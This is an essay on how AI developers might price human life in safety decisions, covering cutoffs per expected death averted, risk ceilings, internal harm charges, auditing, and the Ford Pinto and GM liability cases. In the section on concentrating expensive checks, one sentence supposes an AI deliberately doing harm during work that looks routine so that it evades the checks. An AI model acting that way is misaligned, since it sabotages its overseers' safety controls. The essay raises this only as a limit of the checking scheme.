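If a developer uses cautious upper estimates for everything to avoid underestimating the danger, it will favour the safety measures it understands least. Suppose one filter reliably averts 10 deaths, while another at the same price probably averts 1 but might avert 20. A developer that ranks them by upper estimates would choose the second filter.

A single disproportion factor, modelled on British safety law, raises the cutoff for every measure without changing their ranking. The factor could make up for harms that the developer's model leaves out. It would be a mistake to use it only because the danger might be larger than the middle estimate, since the average already includes that possibility.

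Upper estimates are more useful for the risk ceiling, which is meant to limit how bad things could get. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover a small set of scenarios. A developer could use a model that gives only a lower bound to compare two filters against the same attack, but couldn't rely on it to show that total risk is below the ceiling.

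### An invented case

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. Its experts think the chance of this over the model's first year is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and consider the three equally likely. The average is 37 in 100,000, or 370 expected deaths. The developer has a cutoff of $10 million and three proposals:

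- A safeguard combines a stricter biology filter with identity checks on customers. It costs $60 million, including lost sales, and removes 40% of the risk.
- A two-month release delay costs $200 million in profit. Engineers would use the time to protect the model against theft, which would remove a further 10% of the original risk with the safeguard already running.
- A research programme costs $24 million. It has a 1-in-10 chance of finding a technique that would halve the risk the safeguard leaves in next year's model. If that model is as dangerous as this one, the programme removes 3% of a year's original risk on average.

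The table shows the cost per expected death averted.

| Measure | Chance of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of 1 in 1,000 | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $15 million | $1.5 million | $0.15 million | $0.4 million |
| Research | $80 million | $8 million | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Delay | $200 million | $20 million | $2 million | $5.4 million |

On the average estimate, all three proposals cost less than the cutoff, so the developer funds them for $284 million. On the middle estimate, it would refuse the delay. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, none of the three is worth funding.

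A tenfold change in the chance of an epidemic changes every price tenfold, so the ranking stays the same and only the number of measures below the cutoff changes. But a change in one measure's chance of success can alter the ranking. If the research has a 1-in-100 chance of success instead of 1 in 10, its price on the average estimate rises from $2.2 million to $22 million, which puts it behind the delay and above the cutoff.

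Suppose the developer also sets a ceiling of 1 in 2,000 (5 in 10,000) on the chance of such an epidemic, which even the highest estimate may not exceed. The safeguard lowers the highest estimate from 10 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and adding the delay lowers it to 5 in 10,000, which just meets the ceiling. The developer would have to delay the release even if its cost-benefit calculation had come out against the delay. With a fixed budget of $210 million, it couldn't afford both the safeguard and the delay, so it would have to find more money or keep the model off the market.

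### Buying information first

Before giving up $200 million on the delay, the developer could study which estimate is right. On the average estimate, the delay averts 37 expected deaths, worth $370 million, for a net gain of $170 million. With a perfect study, the developer would delay only if the chance is 1 in 1,000. The delay would then avert 100 expected deaths, for a net gain of $800 million, but this happens only a third of the time, so the average gain is $267 million. The study is worth up to the difference, about $97 million, for this decision alone. It would have to finish before the release date, because holding the release for the result would also cost money.

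Real studies are much less decisive. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those who had help from mid-2025 models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Learning these results and seeing one another's forecasts lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of their forecasts narrowed considerably.

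If a study lowered the invented developer's average estimate by the same third, the price of the delay would rise from $5.4 million to $8.1 million per expected death averted. That is below the cutoff, so the developer would still delay, and the study would have no value for that decision. Before paying for a study, a developer should work out what result would change its decision. For this developer to decide against the delay, its average estimate would have to fall by almost half.

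### Company budgets and internal charges

A central committee could run the whole procedure and give each team money for the measures it approves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule for checking the total, based on a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb, who showed that under broad assumptions a company should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. In the invented case, the expected loss is 370 deaths at $10 million each, or $3.7 billion, so the limit is about $1.4 billion and the developer's total of $284 million is well within it.

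The rule is only a rough check, because it assumes that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. A $50 million repair that eliminates an expected loss of $100 million is worth buying, even though it costs half the loss. The developer also has to include harm to outsiders in the loss. If it counted only what it might lose in court, 37% of that could be far too little.

A developer could instead charge each team for the harm it risks. Some companies do this with carbon dioxide, charging departments for every tonne they emit so that managers look for reductions that head office wouldn't know about. An AI developer could set the charge at $10 million for each expected death from a team's product. A team whose product carries 5 expected deaths would pay $50 million. If the team found a $6 million design change that halved that number, its charge would fall by $25 million,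 so it would make the change without asking a committee.

The comparison with carbon is weak on the most important point, measurement. A company can work out its emissions from its fuel and electricity bills, but expected deaths come from a model that relies on many judgements. The team could save $10 million by persuading the risk analysts to lower their estimate from 5 deaths to 4, and that might be easier than making the product safer. A product with a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would carry a charge of $82 billion, which no team could pay.

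Some safety measures also belong to no single team. The research programme in the invented case would mainly benefit next year's model, so the team releasing this year's model would have no reason to fund it. A developer could sensibly charge teams for frequent, measurable harms and use a central budget for shared security and research. It would still need a company-wide ceiling on the total risk of catastrophe, because several teams could each pay for small risks that add up to a large one.

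### Concentrating the expensive checks

A charge per unit of harm would also encourage teams to spend most on their riskiest work. Ozzie Gooen argues in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that developers can afford very expensive checks if they limit them to the small share of tasks where a catastrophe could start. The usual objection to costly safety, that a careless competitor will undercut any company that pays for it, assumes that the company pays on every task.

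Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running AI agents, and their work causes 100 expected deaths a year. Extra checks would halve the risk of any task but multiply its cost by 100. Checking every task would add $99 billion a year and avert 50 expected deaths, at about $2 billion per death averted. If the riskiest 0.1% of tasks account for 80 of the 100 expected deaths, checking only those would add $99 million and avert 40, at about $2.5 million each.

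The developer has to identify the dangerous tasks. Gooen suggests starting with obvious candidates, such as developing and deploying frontier models, and redesigning work so that the dangerous part is small. Companies already do this when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else file a request. If the developer could identify only half the dangerous tasks, the price would double to about $5 million, which is still below a $10 million cutoff. Sorting tasks by danger would fail more badly if an AI deliberately did harm during work that looked routine.

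### Taking compute from customers or from research

A developer that wants more compute for safety has to take it from something else. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The comparison uses the model described earlier, in which a developer starts with 5% of its compute in safety, 45% serving customers and 50% in capability research. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18-month race to surpass top human experts, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late.

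At the level of safety spending customers can fund, moving a percentage point of compute to safety reduces the hazard 25% more if it comes from research than if it comes from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each advance. But taking compute from research also delays the finished system, and capability research needs its compute until then. Gan therefore ranks the two sources by how much the hazard falls per unit of service customers lose.

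If customers could use all the freed compute at the end of the race, taking compute from them removes more hazard per unit of lost service than taking it from research (0.084 versus 0.062). If they could use none of it, research is the better source of compute. The better source changes when customers would have about 63.5% of all compute after the race.

Putting more compute into safety early lowers the risk further. The fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, mentioned earlier, assumes that safety gets a constant share of compute. If the developer instead starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and tapers to 5% by the halfway point, the chance falls to 51% for the same loss of service. Early safety research protects against every later danger, and customers lose less because the early models are weaker. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach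 lowers it to 14%.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, an estimate adapted from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts. In a version where the danger continues, the constant split leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The best source of compute also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If it loses value fast enough, research should contribute compute even when customers could use all the freed compute. Gan measures service with an index instead of dollars, so the model can compare sources of compute but doesn't produce a price per death.

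Gan also tests what a regulator would gain from better information, using 13 versions of how safety research might work. When safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, a fixed split chosen in advance leaves a risk within 0.15 percentage points of the best split among those tested. When it does speed them up, the risk under the fixed split can be 5.9 points higher than under the best one. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning whether safety research speeds up capabilities than from learning how productive it is.

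### Who should set and check the figures

A team with a product to release has a reason to choose a low value for a life and a low estimate of risk. It makes sense for the board to set the cutoff and ceiling, perhaps starting from a government value of a statistical life (VSL), and for staff outside the product teams to estimate the risks. Outsiders then have to check the work.

Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought developers should build at least the basic risk models, since they know their systems best, and outside evaluators should challenge those models with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't also audit it. The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly risk ceiling, for example 1% existential risk per company, and would go further by having outside assessors judge whether each company meets it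 (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

Auditors can check parts of the calculation, even though they have no record of catastrophes against which to check the final probability. They could test whether a filter blocks as many dangerous requests as the developer assumed, or whether a delay cost as much as the developer predicted. They can also score the accuracy of the people who supply the estimates. Before the laboratory trial, the median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with AI help would complete the main tasks, and the median forecaster with a strong record predicted 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. A developer that relied only on the virologists would have badly overestimated this effect, though one trial doesn't prove that virologists are poor judges of risk.

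A developer would also need better accounts. Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute as a whole "rather than by individual workload", and its 6% figure for safety relied on best-effort labels. An auditor couldn't confirm from such records that $60 million went to a safeguard.

Estimates also go out of date. Most workshop participants thought developers should revise them when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. To do this, the developer has to record the evidence behind each assumption. If a new model makes a filter half as effective, the filter's cost per death averted doubles, and the developer needs to know which past decisions relied on the old figure.

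Participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving sensitive details, such as how an attack might work, only to trusted technical bodies. The board could still publish its cutoff, its ceiling, and the total cost and expected benefit of the measures it funded and those it refused. Outsiders could then dispute the value it put on a death without needing the sensitive details.

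## What are the dangers of stating a price?

A company that writes down a price on human life may later have to defend it in front of people its product has injured. American carmakers wrote down such prices in the 1970s, and lawyers were still using them against the industry in the late 1990s.

### Ford's fuel-leak memo

In 1973, Ford's engineers compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in vehicle rollovers with the value of the harm this would avert. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the calculation.

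| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths averted | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries averted | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires averted | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The change would have cost almost three times what Ford thought it was worth. Subtracting the $13.5 million for injuries and vehicles from the cost leaves $124 million for 180 deaths, or about $690,000 each. Ford's opposition to the change therefore implies a price of at most $690,000 per death averted. American prices have risen roughly sevenfold since then, so that is about $5 million in today's money. With a VSL of $10 million and Ford's other figures, the change would have been well worth making.

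The memo became notorious through *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones article about Ford's small, cheap Pinto. The article describes a Pinto that stalled on a Minneapolis highway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind at 28 miles per hour. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying the victims of such crashes would be cheaper than an $11 repair.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that this version is wrong. According to a summary of his findings on the legal blog Overlawyered, the memo covered American cars in general, dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end collisions, and didn't consider the cost of lawsuits. Ford had prepared it for the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to argue against a proposed rule.

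Schwartz didn't clear Ford entirely. The trial record suggested that other changes costing about $9 would have made the Pinto noticeably safer, and he found it plausible that Ford rejected them to save money, knowing that more people might die. The crash statistics are mixed. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites figures from Schwartz's study showing that Pintos had slightly fewer fatal accidents with fire than small cars in general, but a death rate in rear-end crashes with fire about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars.

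The best-known lawsuit followed a 1972 crash that killed a Pinto's driver and severely burned a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes that lawyers used the rollover memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But the document that the appeal court called highly relevant was a 1971 report, which recommended saving Ford $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to install parts that cost $4 to $8 per car.

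General Motors (GM) had a similar memo, in which one of its engineers valued a death at $200,000 in 1973 and concluded that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, later reduced to about $1 billion, to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi, an economist, calculates that with a proper value of a statistical life (VSL) the benefit would have been $77 per car, so GM's mistake was to set the price too low. One juror objected to the use of numbers at all, complaining that to GM "we're just like numbers".

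### Viscusi's mock juries

Viscusi tested whether a better analysis would have protected these companies. He gave 489 adults eligible for jury service different versions of an invented case. In the case, a carmaker had declined to spend $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have averted ten expected deaths, a cost of $4 million per death averted. Courts had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A second study with 206 people added two more versions.

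| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

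The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi argues that this happened because jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt that a punishment had to exceed it.

Some of the punishment was reasonable. By American regulators' current standards, a company should pay $4 million to avert a death, so jurors who thought the company had undervalued life reached that view before NHTSA did. But that doesn't explain why jurors were more lenient toward a company that hadn't analysed the risk at all.

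The participants answered a survey alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case and judges often reduce jury awards. The psychologist Robert MacCoun also found the result unsurprising after the Pinto scandal, and suggests in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that people had good reason to remember the $11 repair.

Juries may find AI catastrophes especially hard to judge. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that mock jurors made their largest errors in cases with a low probability of a large loss, and that state judges did better. Better instructions may not be enough, since Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions.

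### Money against sacred values

Experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), help explain the hostility. Participants judged a hospital administrator who could either pay $1 million for a child's liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. They disliked the administrator for choosing the other needs. They also thought less of an administrator who chose the child after long thought than of one who chose the child immediately. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide.

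Tetlock calls an exchange of money for something people hold sacred a taboo trade-off. On this account, a developer that carefully calculates whether to buy a filter could offend people even if it buys the filter. It would do better to describe the decision as a choice between saving some lives and saving others. Viscusi's most successful version did this by mentioning other design changes that might save more lives at less cost. That description is honest only if the developer spends the savings on other safety measures. If the money goes to shareholders, the developer is trading lives for money, which is what people find offensive.

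### Is it safer not to calculate?

A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from these cases that it should leave its prices unstated. GM seems to have gone further. A confidential memo told staff to avoid words such as "safety", "defect" and "dangerous" in reports. Managers used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits helped create this culture, but admits that nobody has established the link.

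In 2014 GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, which it had linked to 13 deaths. Viscusi calculates that preventing those deaths was worth $118 million at a VSL of $9.1 million, while recalling the cars earlier would have cost an estimated $100 million. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the benefit to $455 million. The calculation uses hindsight, but even a rough analysis at the time might have shown GM that the faulty switch was more than an inconvenience.

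The extra legal risk from doing an analysis is small compared with the value of the lives at stake. In Viscusi's experiment, the median award rose by at most $9 million, less than the value of averting one death. For society, an analysis is therefore worth the legal risk if it leads a developer to avert even one more death. The developer may still refuse to do one, because it pays the award while other people get most of the benefit. It might also fear an award as large as GM's.

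### Protection for honest analysis

In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi argues that courts should judge a company's safety decisions, not whether it analysed them. He proposes a safe harbour for companies that follow the government's own methods and use the Department of Transportation's VSL. If the analysis showed that a safety measure wasn't worth its cost, the company could use it as a defence, but the victims' lawyers couldn't introduce it. If the measure was worth its cost and the company refused it, the analysis would have no protection. In a stronger version, the department would review and approve analyses in advance.

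Measure D from the earlier examples costs $20 million per expected death averted. That is above a $10 million cutoff, so the developer could refuse it and keep its safe-harbour protection. The developer would lose that protection if it refused measure B, which averts five deaths for $10 million. But if its analysts reduced their estimate for B from five deaths to half a death, B would also appear to cost $20 million per death, and the safe harbour would cover the refusal.

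AI regulators don't have crash records like those car regulators have, so a safe harbour for AI would need an outside body to review developers' probability estimates before any accident. Otherwise, the safe harbour would reward the developers that most underestimate the danger.

### People who never agreed

Some critics object to pricing lives, however well a company does it. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, recalls a philosopher who called one of his papers the most immoral he had ever read. Viscusi replies that economists measure how people at risk themselves trade money for safety, rather than imposing a value on them.

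That is a good answer for a worker who accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for an extra $910 a year. It is weaker for someone who has never used AI and might die in an epidemic that a model helped to start, because that person didn't choose the risk and nobody is paying them to take it.

People also seem to demand far more to accept a new risk than they will pay to remove an old one. In a survey Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay $1.04 more for an insecticide that lowered the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When researchers asked about a product that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it at any discount, and the others wanted $2.86 off, almost 14 times as much per unit of risk. Viscusi suspects that part of the gap is an overreaction and would keep the ordinary VSL unless someone shows otherwise. If even half of the gap reflects a real loss, a $10 million cutoff is much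 too low for a danger that a developer imposes on strangers.

The best reply to the consent objection is that nobody could run an airline or a power station if everyone it endangered could veto it. The lack of consent is a strong reason to set a higher price and to let a government choose it, but it doesn't show that leaving the price unstated would treat anyone with more respect.

### Who gains and who is at risk

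Suppose a new model is worth $10 billion to its developer and customers, and carries 200 expected deaths spread evenly over the world's population. If each death is valued at $10 million, the total is $2 billion, so the release passes a cost-benefit test even though most of the people at risk get nothing from the model.

Economists usually answer that the winners gain enough to compensate everyone else, but in practice the winners rarely do so. Here, $2 billion split among everyone would be about 24 cents each, and sending it would probably cost more. The developer could instead spend the money on vaccines and disease surveillance, which would benefit many of the same people. The developer needs a price on harm to know how much it owes.

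A price can also make matters worse if it depends on income. A developer that valued American deaths at $10 million and deaths in a poor country at $1 million would buy a filter costing $2 million per death prevented only for Americans. The usual argument for the lower figure is that poorer people would rather have the money than the extra safety. That makes sense when they keep the money, but here the developer keeps it by skipping the filter. A single price for everyone avoids this unequal protection.

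### Rights hidden in a total

Adding up costs and benefits can also conceal a serious wrong to a few people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a television technician trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's loss is comparable to his pain.

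A safety filter could raise the same problem. Suppose it averts four expected deaths, worth $40 million at a $10 million VSL, but annoys a billion users by five cents' worth each, or $50 million in total. The totals favour removing the filter. That may be fine if the users themselves face the danger. Without the filter, each has a 1-in-250-million chance of dying, and avoiding that chance is worth four cents, so the average user would rather not have the filter. If bystanders face the danger instead, removing the filter spares the users a small annoyance by putting other people's lives at risk.

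A developer can answer much of this objection by ruling some things out before it calculates anything. It could refuse to leave an identifiable person in serious danger to save money. It could also limit the risk to any one person, as British regulators do. A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid almost everything, so even someone who cares mainly about rights has to decide how much risk violates them.

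### A cutoff as permission

People may treat a stated price as a fee for causing harm. NHTSA could fine GM at most $35 million for failing to report the ignition defect. A company that saw this fine as a fee for not reporting would pay it rather than spend $100 million on a recall. Viscusi would instead charge $9.1 million for each expected death, so that the fine grew with the damage.

A developer with a $10 million cutoff might likewise refuse measure D and stop thinking about it. But under the same cutoff it must buy A, B and C, which it could otherwise refuse. Reconsidering rejected measures regularly is a better remedy than dropping the cutoff. If D's cost fell as sharply as the compute cost of Anthropic's classifiers did, D would cost less than $1 million per death averted, and the developer could not justify refusing it.

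### Lowering the estimate

The most practical danger is that a developer can meet any price by changing its probability estimates. If the cutoff is $10 million per death averted, a developer that wants to avoid paying $10 million for measure B only has to lower its estimate from five deaths averted to less than one.

The analyst may be able to do that without an obvious lie. Righetti's range for bioterrorism deaths was so wide that an analyst could lower an estimate fivefold and still defend it. Raising the cutoff makes this harder but doesn't solve the problem. If the board doubles the cutoff to $20 million, the analyst has to get the estimate below half a death, which may still be within the range.

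A stated price at least makes this kind of manipulation easier to look for. If the developer has committed itself to $10 million, it can't explain a refusal by quietly changing the price, so critics can concentrate on the probability. Auditors can also look for a pattern in the forecasts they can check. If an honest analyst's forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, ten in a row would all be too low only about once in 1,000 times. Such a run would be a good reason to distrust the catastrophe estimates as well.

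### Leaving the price unstated

One advantage of not stating a price is that board members who disagree about the value of a life can still agree to buy a particular filter. Making them settle on a number first might delay the filter for months. Some people also think that refusing to name a price expresses respect for life.

But a company that doesn't state a price still makes the trade-off. The RAND analysts who didn't want to price aircrews' lives ended up pricing them at zero. Without a stated price, a company may never notice contradictions like those in the EPA's asbestos decisions, and people at risk can't argue that the figure is too low. A manager can manipulate the estimates just as easily, and doesn't have to explain which one changed.

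### Who gets to see the price

A developer that uses a price only internally can make its decisions more consistent, but only its employees can challenge the figure. The company also can't rely on the price staying private. Lawyers suing Ford gave its memo to Mother Jones before the trial, and few readers learned why Ford had written it. A developer should probably write its analysis so that outsiders can understand it and see what the figures don't cover.

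If a developer shows its price and estimates to auditors, they can independently check whether it follows its own rule. Auditors can also see details that would help an attacker if published, such as which dangerous requests a filter fails to block. They are most useful if they can publish their conclusions without the developer's permission, which METR could not do when it reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report.

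Attackers learn almost nothing from a published price. The public doesn't learn much either, because two developers with the same price can disagree about how many deaths a safety measure would avert. To tell the developers apart, the public would also need the costs and expected benefits of the measures each one funded and rejected.

Publishing a price also carries a commercial risk, because a rival could advertise that it would never put a price on human life, even if it spent less on safety. But a developer that publishes its price before an accident lets people judge that price while the victims are still unknown. In court, jurors compare an $11 part with a particular person who has died, and Viscusi thinks this makes it very hard for them to see the decision as it looked beforehand. None of the companies in his experiments had published its price in advance, so nobody knows whether jurors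 would treat such a company more leniently.
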